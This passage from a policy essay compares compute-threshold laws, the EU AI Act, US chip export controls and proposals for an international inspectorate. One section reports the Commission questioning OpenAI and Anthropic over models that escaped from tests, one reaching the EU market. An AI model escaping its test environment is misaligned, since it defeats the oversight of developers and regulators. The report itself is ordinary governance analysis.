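Fines go up to $1 million per violation, and only large frontier developers can incur them. The 90-day run in the example uses about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A start-up could raise that from investors before it had any revenue. It would still have to report incidents, but it could not be fined under the act for failing to do so.

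New York adopted California's thresholds in March 2026, when the governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York adds a registration requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The office may ask for more, but the act's list does not include data centres or compute. The companies share the office's costs.

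New York is also gaining some capacity to test models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced systems and help the office review companies' safety plans.

Illinois went further on outside checks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit. The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the auditor see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes or copies. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.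 The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its safety plan and met its publishing duties, but does not have to recalculate the compute used.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and its implementing decree sets the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for cumulative training compute. The decree also considers how advanced a system is and how seriously it could affect people, so compute alone does not bring a system under the safety duties. Developers of covered systems must assess and reduce risks, monitor for incidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate and order corrections, and a company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

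The table compares the four laws. The Illinois penalties come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments.

| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services, Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services, Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
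| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency, Attorney General, private auditors | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | January 2026 | No comparable fixed deadline | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won |

These sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier run. Congress could also override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and according to Mondaq, the Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace the states' separate ones.

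China appears to have no compute threshold in force. Belfield lists a draft Chinese AI law among the texts that adopted one, but the government has not enacted the draft. China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Some providers must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, whatever the size of the training run. The rules do not cover a company that trains a very large model and keeps it for internal research.

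### The powers that EU members handed to the Commission

The European Union is the only case where states have given a common body power over developers based on training compute. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. The Commission can investigate a developer without the consent of the government where that developer is based.

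The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. About 3,250 H100s could do that much computation in 90 days. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took twice that amount. The Commission's guidelines also use 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that a model will cross it. Companies plan large runs well ahead, so the Commission can receive notice before training ends. No American law has required such notice since Biden's order was revoked.

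A developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

The European Commission can also change the threshold by adopting a delegated act. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member governments sit, objects within three months. A single government cannot block it, because the Council needs a qualified majority to object. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them.

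The EU may soon need its power to adjust the compute threshold. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, which amounts to tenfold growth in about 20 months. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. If the documents it demands from a developer are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and then order safety measures, restrictions or a withdrawal. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

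So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither seems to have covered compute. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also received requests.

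On 6 November the Commission, which has much stronger powers than any American state, sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from tests. According to ECO, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that her staff had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture. She also said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that a formal investigation could follow.

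The escapes also raised the question of whether the act applies to models before release, which matters for any control of training. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the Commission's powers as covering evaluations before release. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If that reading holds, a developer could have to notify the Commission of a training run, but the Commission could do little about the model until it was sold or escaped.

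### The dispute over compute as a proxy for risk

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker objects to the whole approach. The efficiency gains and workarounds described earlier let small models catch up with large ones, so in her view no fixed threshold matches a given level of risk for long. She also found no good evidence that risk jumps at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. She would prefer thresholds that change as the field advances, combined with other measures of risk.

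Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is a crude measure. They would use it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and then use tests of those models' abilities to determine what precautions the developer must take. Training compute is easy to calculate and, as Belfield stressed, the figure is available before training. Belfield adds that a company able to pay for a frontier run can easily afford the tests, and that the threshold exempts smaller companies.

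This reply is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds burden harmless models, since the developer of a large but harmless model only has to run a round of tests. It is a weaker answer to Hooker's worry about small models, because a dangerous model below the threshold doesn't trigger the tests. The EU's power to designate such a model helps only if someone notices it. Lowering the threshold would cover more dangerous models, but also a rapidly growing number of ordinary ones.

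The usefulness of a compute filter also depends on the tests that follow it. In California, large developers assess their own models and publish summaries. South Korea also relies on the developer's assessment, and auditors in Illinois will check a company's procedures. The Commission has the power to evaluate a model itself but has not announced any such evaluation. Governments have enacted the filter in Heim and Koessler's scheme, which is easy to write into law, but they mostly rely on companies for the tests.

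### Data centres and their customers

A developer who wants to hide a training run will not report it, so an overseer has reason to ask whoever owns the chips. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, as Ansari describes it, each provider would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

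If the warning came at a quarter of 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 17.5 million H100-hours, a customer could avoid it by splitting a 10²⁶ FLOP run equally among five providers, using 14 million hours at each. Splitting a run makes training slower and harder, which offers some protection. To detect split runs, providers would have to pool their records, across borders if some of the chips were abroad.

Biden's order required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Vanguard USA (2026) describes an American export rule of November 2026 that makes data centres check who owns or controls the companies they serve. Belfield proposes adding regular, anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, and later inspections to check the reports against the hardware. None of the threshold laws described above requires such reports or inspections.

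Malaysia has no compute threshold, but it may soon require data centres to declare some of their AI chips. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) adds that he wants to know who is behind each site, and that 55 of 117 approved projects are operating. He later limited the chip requirement to chips that fall under American export controls, so the United States will in effect decide which chips Malaysia counts. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports this change and adds that a bill on data centres should reach parliament in 2027.

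Malaysia is starting with little information about who imports and uses AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that importers of AI chips need no licence and data centres need not name their users, though the industry estimates that about half of the data centres' 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. The newspaper's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and that he has asked the United States for a list of buyers.

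Electricity figures cannot replace a declaration. A building that draws 50 megawatts could power about 39,000 H100s, ignoring cooling, or it could house only ordinary servers. Power use can still contradict a declaration, for instance if an operator imports thousands of chips and its consumption hardly rises. Many operators also rent out only space and power, and their tenants bring the machines. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times, points out that such operators may know little about the end users of the chips.

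### Runs abroad and developers who can move

National laws apply to some foreign developers because of where their customers are. New York's act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that where a company is headquartered does not determine whether it is covered. The EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on its market, so a developer in Shanghai that wants European customers has to respond to the Commission's inquiries.

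If a developer trains a model abroad and uses it only internally, or sells it only at home, neither New York nor the Commission has much power over it. Even if the developer later brings the model to either market, the law takes effect only after the training is over. A trained model can be moved quickly, since a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each fill about two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in under half an hour.

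These laws also exempt some government work. SB 53 excludes the risks of lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A rival state may care most about training runs for this exempt work. Even if every company in California filed complete and accurate reports, the United States might still be unable to reassure China about a training run for the Pentagon.

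Few developers have reason to leave now, because the laws require little and the fines are low. That would change if a government began to delay or forbid training runs. A company could then rent chips in a country without a compute threshold, and its staff could stay where they are. Belfield proposes letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. A government can impose that condition on companies at home, but it can impose it on developers abroad only if it controls the supply of chips.

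## How far does one state's control of chips reach abroad?

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and factories in other countries need American software and machines to make them. Since October 2022, the US government has used this position to decide who may buy the most advanced chips. In November 2026 it also claimed some authority over who may rent them in data centres abroad.

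### How an export licence works at a distance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the American system of chip export controls. A company that wants to export a controlled chip must apply to BIS for a licence, which BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. American control continues after the first sale, because anyone who later ships the chip to another country or passes it to someone else in the same country must also apply for a licence.

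Most advanced chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but BIS can still regulate them because American law also covers some foreign goods. Under the general rule, described in Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, a foreign product falls under American control if at least 25% of its content is American, or 10% when it goes to a country under sanctions. The foreign direct product rule goes further. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that it can cover an item with no American parts that never enters the United States, if its maker used American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories depend on all three.

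BIS has little direct power over a company in Taiwan or Malaysia, but it can put the company on the Entity List, a register of buyers who need a licence for American goods. A chip factory on that list could lose access to machines, spare parts and software, so foreign firms usually comply.

A licence requirement can depend on the product, the destination, the buyer, or what the buyer will do with the product (an end-use control). BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Its TPP is the same in 8-bit arithmetic, because it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.

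### From the first chip controls to sales in China

The first rule, of 7 October 2022, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It covered only chips that exchanged data with other chips above a set speed, and Nvidia soon designed versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. A year later BIS dropped that test and, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because Chinese buyers were using other countries as transit points. Since November 2023, companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China have needed a licence wherever they operate. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters of this in May. Another round of controls in December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory and put 140 more organisations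 on the Entity List.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some advanced models, with easier terms for 18 favoured countries and limits on how much computing power many others could receive. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the American law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Congress's audit office found a year later that the announcement was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until the government submitted it to Congress. The audit office can't make BIS enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so its finding mostly added to the confusion over the rule's status.

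President Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds. The rule that followed (Federal Register, 2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of this class. Under the rule, sales of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States, and they must not cause delays for American customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen out unauthorised remote users.

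These conditions show how much a supplier's government can ask of a foreign buyer, but most of them protect American customers, and none limits the size of a training run.

### The November 2026 rule, clause by clause

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS (2026) announced a new rule to close this gap, which it said was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS released the text on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

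The main clause is a worldwide end-use control, § 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the sum over all the chips involved) to companies from listed countries. The listed countries are Macau and the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, is in one of them. A supplier also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the centre provides or will provide this much. There are no general exceptions, and BIS reviews applications case by case. A supplier does not need a licence if the listed companies use the chips only for systems that recommend products or content, but it must report this to BIS. National Law Review's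 *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the clause does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported.

An operator cannot escape the limit by dividing chips among several buildings. Sites count together if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if the only link between them is digital. The clause also covers indirect customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a Singaporean company that rents chips and trains a model for a Chinese company would count toward the limit.

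To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a supplier must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers and be able to give them to BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership and control. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS therefore relies on chip suppliers to check their customers' customers, but suppliers can only compare documents and have no power to enter a building or inspect a workload.

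The most unusual duties arise after delivery. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later leases 800 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, so the operator needs an American licence even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this holds even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers must warn the recipients of new deliveries about this duty. Data centres that already served listed companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

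BIS also claims that part of the ban was already in force. A 2023 control covers chips shipped "for an entity" with headquarters in a listed country, and BIS now reads this to include chips shipped to a foreign data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. It invites companies that broke the 2023 control under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "significant but contestable". WilmerHale finds it unclear whether BIS has the legal authority to impose every part of the new rule, and notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers to remote access.

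Another clause adds five countries where advanced chips need a licence whatever their use: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher there. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review, these reports cover the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They would give BIS a partial chip registry for the five countries, and they contain much of the information that Malaysia's trade minister says his government lacks. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials.

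Lawyers disagree about whether the United Arab Emirates is a sixth country on the list. Holland & Knight include it, with an exception for approved entities, while A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and Morrison Foerster list only the other five. Chips for most of the Middle East already needed a licence before 2026, and a separate rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), had changed the terms for the Emirates in July. The clause that Holland & Knight describe may carry over that arrangement.

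The last major clause concerns chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. It leaves those factories fewer ways to show that such a chip is not an advanced data-centre chip, and requires a licence if the designer lacks approval. Holland & Knight note that it also affects designers in Israel, who cannot use one of the two routes to approval.

### What 12 million TPP can train

A total processing performance of 12 million is equivalent to 758 H100s, at 15,832 each. Their combined peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 40% of peak they perform 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about ten and a half years.

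| Training compute | Rule or proposal that uses the figure | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | Biden's threshold for biological models | 4 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | 39 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Systemic risk under the EU's AI Act | Just over a year |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California, New York, Illinois, South Korea | 10.5 years |

A limit of 758 chips is far lower than needed to stop a frontier run in a single data centre. It makes more sense against a company that collects capacity from many suppliers. If the limit were 15,000 chips, a Chinese developer could assemble the 32,500 H100s for a 90-day frontier run from three unconnected data centres without a licence. With a limit of 758, it would need 43 data centres. These would count as linked once they worked together on one model, but a supplier that deals with only one of them might never find out.

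The limit also affects work that needs much less compute than a frontier training run. With 758 H100s, a company could typically fine-tune a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in under 39 days, since fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the original compute. The limit covers both training models and running them for customers, so a Chinese company serving a finished chatbot from Singapore draws on the same allowance.

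Both features suit a government that wants to limit a rival's total computing power, which is a different aim from overseeing dangerous training runs. A French company can rent 100,000 H100s in Malaysia without coming under the 12 million TPP clause. BIS also learns little about the models anyone trains, because suppliers collect information on customers, not workloads.

Such a low limit is hard to police. The 95 servers that hold 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Enforcing the new limit depends on honest customer records and on suppliers willing to question buyers whose business they want to keep.

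### Evidence of effect

The controls have made advanced chips harder to buy in China, but their effect on Chinese access to computing power is less clear, because some of the demand moved to other countries. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its rules. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described the Chinese company ByteDance as one of the largest customers of several American cloud companies, and put Malaysia's expansion at around three gigawatts over a few years.

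Patel's figure is more than double the 1.4 gigawatts that the industry reported for Malaysia in late 2026, so it probably included sites still under construction. If half of the 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market, as the industry estimates, and all of that power went to H100 servers, it would run about 550,000 chips. The true number must be well below that, since cooling takes some of the power and many of the servers are ordinary ones. But rented capacity on anything like this scale would have made up for much of what Chinese companies could not buy.

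American prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases in which buyers in third countries gave false information about the end user and sent the chips on to China. One case, announced in December 2025, involved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutions give only a minimum for the amount smuggled, and a rise in their number may reflect either more smuggling or better enforcement.

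BIS has few people to enforce its rules abroad. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers posted overseas, and they checked goods of every kind. The November rule gives it much more to supervise, since any foreign data centre with Chinese customers may now need a licence. BIS has tried to make up for its small staff by shifting the work to suppliers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations.

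China's own chips are the other limit on American control. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei without ASML's most advanced machines, using a process several years behind TSMC's. In May 2025 BIS tried to restrict the use of these chips worldwide. It warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules because their makers may have used American technology without permission, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The warning may discourage buyers in Europe or the Gulf, but it can hardly stop a data centre in China from using Chinese chips.

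China also has its own export controls. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In October 2025 it announced rules on rare earths that would have covered foreign products with even tiny amounts of Chinese material, much like the American rules on foreign-made goods. The United States and China each control goods the other needs, and they have already bargained over these controls. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes an American rule that extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. The rule took effect in September 2025, and BIS suspended it six weeks later after trade talks with China. China suspended its new rare-earth rules for a year at the same time.

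### Congress and the allied suppliers

Several bills in Congress would make parts of the policy harder for a president to reverse. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location, such as the timing test. The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, as it can with arms sales. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over rented computing. WilmerHale reports that the remote access bill has some support in both parties but has not become law. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

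The proposed MATCH Act would press allied governments to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and would extend American rules to their companies if they did not. American law alone leaves a gap because ASML is Dutch, Tokyo Electron is Japanese, and both sell machines that Chinese chip factories need. Allies have coordinated before. Mondaq describes the American equipment rules of October 2023 as an apparent attempt to reach parity with restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had recently adopted. An older forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, so Russia can block its decisions.

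In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. Japan, South Korea and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration. The declaration is not binding, and no member has to consult the others before issuing an export licence, so for now the partnership is closer to an industrial alliance than to a system of oversight. It could still help the United States keep allied suppliers aligned with its policies, and it could later give suppliers a place to agree on common conditions for selling chips.

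### The case for and against control by one state

A government that controls a vital supply can act quickly. The November rule took effect three days after BIS released it, whereas a treaty with the same content would have needed years of negotiation and the consent of China and Malaysia. Export controls also apply to governments that would never sign such a treaty, and they use existing licensing offices and penalties. If a dangerous training run were only months away, no international body could be ready in time, and a supplier's refusal to sell might be the only tool.

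This speed comes from leaving the people the rule affects out of the decision. Malaysian operators now need a foreign agency's permission to rent out chips they own. A company in the United States can train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP without notifying the federal government, while a Chinese company can rent 758 chips in Singapore only if the provider has an American licence. Other governments have good reason to see this as a defence of American leadership in AI, which is roughly how the US government describes it. They would find a safety rule easier to accept if it also applied to the United States.

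The chip industry has long argued that the controls undermine themselves. SIA (2024), the American semiconductor association, wrote that overseas markets account for more than 80% of American chip sales and pay for the research that keeps American firms ahead. The association has an interest in selling more, its figure covers all chips and not only the controlled ones, and AI chip makers have plenty of money for research in 2026. The more serious worry is that every restriction makes Huawei's chips more attractive to Chinese companies and gives other countries that fear being restricted next a reason to keep a second supplier. Chinese leaders wanted an independent chip industry well before 2022, but the controls guaranteed that industry a large home market.

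The most serious weakness for oversight is that everything depends on one government's policy. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the United States issued a worldwide licensing rule, announced that it would not enforce it, allowed sales of the H200 to China, and restricted the rental of the same chip in Malaysia. A foreign government that accepted inspections in return for chips could not be sure the offer would still stand after the next trade negotiation. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would make the bargain more dependable by committing all the exporting states to the same conditions, and an international agency would decide whether a country had met them.

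## How would an international inspectorate for training compute work?

A country that accepts inspections in return for chips wants protection against the supplier later cutting it off, and the supplier wants proof that the inspections are real. An international inspectorate could offer both if states gave it the power to collect reports, enter data centres and publish its findings. No such body exists, but researchers have designed several. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating one.

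### Why states delegate, and what they fear

In 1998 the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that states act through formal organisations, rather than dealing with each other directly, because organisations are centralised and partly independent. A permanent staff saves governments from negotiating every procedure anew, and its independence lets it provide neutral information. If American intelligence announced that a Chinese data centre had broken a limit on training, China would deny it, and most other governments wouldn't know whom to believe. The findings of an inspectorate that had measured both countries' data centres by the same method would be harder to dismiss. Abbott and Snidal also noted that states sometimes accept from an organisation what they would refuse from a rival. A government that could never admit American officials to its data centres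 might admit an agency's inspectors, even if a few of them were American.

*Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, edited by Darren Hawkins and colleagues (2006), treats states as principals who conditionally grant authority to an agent. Delegating to an inspectorate would give states access to expertise, since few governments employ engineers who can repeat part of a training run or interpret a cluster's power signal. It would also make their promises more credible. A government that has pledged to restrain its own developers will be tempted to relax those restraints when a rival catches up, but it will hesitate longer if an outside body is going to report it.

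States that delegate inspection lose some control, because the agent may do less than they asked or pursue aims of its own. An inspectorate could inspect a host country leniently to keep its access, or expand from counting chips to judging which models people should have. States can guard against this with detailed rules, regular reports, a say in appointments, and the power to cut the budget. But these controls also reduce the independence that made the agency worth having. If the United States could cut the funds of an inspectorate that had criticised an American company, China would stop believing its reports on American companies.

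### An agency backed by the supply of chips

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would write safeguards for frontier training, check that members follow them, and promote research and access to AI, including help with skills and computing infrastructure. This support would give countries without a frontier developer a reason to join.

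Member states would put the agency's standards into their own laws. A company would notify its national regulator of a planned run, later submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually need the regulator's approval. The agency would start with the simplest checks, such as comparing a company's published safety policy with what it did. Remote monitoring would come next, then visits by the agency's own auditors to the largest clusters. Belfield calls these visits a long-term goal and points out that the IAEA took more than a decade after its founding to agree on its inspection model.

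The agency's findings would matter because of a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Exporting states would promise not to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The model is Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states outside the IAEA's safeguards. Belfield would build the agreement in four steps:

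1. Six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) report chip transfers to a registry.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips in its possession, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers add security functions to the chips, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Exporters refuse large sales to countries outside the scheme.

The agreement needs few signatories, because the critical firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It also would not affect most of the chip trade, since only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip. According to Belfield, these governments would have a reason to take part even without American pressure, because once they had regulated their own developers, they would not want to supply a "compute haven" that attracted business by leaving developers unregulated.

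He also argues that the threat is strong because countries cannot stockpile advanced chips, which go out of date within years or even months. A country that lost its supply could keep training with the chips it had, so it would fall behind only gradually, as those chips went out of date.

The threat to withhold chips is weakest against the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. In 2024 he thought an independent Chinese supply was years if not decades away, but the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is already making AI chips for Huawei. American companies design most of the chips, and US allies are unlikely to stop making them for the United States. The United States would also have trouble qualifying for certification,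 because no federal law requires developers to give notice of a frontier training run.

Belfield concedes that countries may see the agreement as unfair, as many see the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it allows only some countries to have a dangerous technology. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers who might resent it. He replies that the export controls already shut countries out, while the agreement would give them a way back in. That might persuade a buyer such as Malaysia, but probably not a government that objects to suppliers writing the conditions.

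### Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposed a lighter body, an International AI Organization that would certify that a country's regulation meets international standards and leave the oversight of companies to the national regulator. Firms would need a licence to train models above a compute threshold, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested level, and cloud providers would refuse service to unlicensed firms. National inspectors would enter the data centres. The organisation could be part of the UN or independent.

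To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, so each new member would make staying outside more expensive. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals since 2023, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and have a means of enforcement. They think other states would have a strong reason to follow if the United States and China adopted such a scheme.

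A certifying body can stay small and needs to know few secrets because it examines regulators rather than models. This also makes it depend heavily on the honesty of governments. A regulator can have good laws and orderly records while another ministry trains an undeclared model, and the proposal covers only civilian AI. The trade restrictions would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can stop a shipment of chips but cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car part with a model from an uncertified country.

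Belfield says his agency differs from this one in degree. An organisation could begin by reviewing regulators and later gain the right to visit data centres, though members that had agreed only to the reviews might refuse the change.

### A treaty that relies on national institutes

Scholefield and colleagues would give the main role to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. By early 2025, Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such institutes. China had no official one, but researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

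Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, the institutes would jointly set a compute threshold and revise it. Above the threshold, institutes or other public bodies would test each model at agreed intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and its handling of risk. Cloud providers would report how much compute their customers used, and sellers would report chip sales. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to pause its development. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and that it needs both the United States and China to be effective.

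Public institutes have already done some of this work. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the two governments were allies. For security reasons, an institute may also be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. The others would then have to accept its results, so China would have to rely on an American institute's assessment of an American model.

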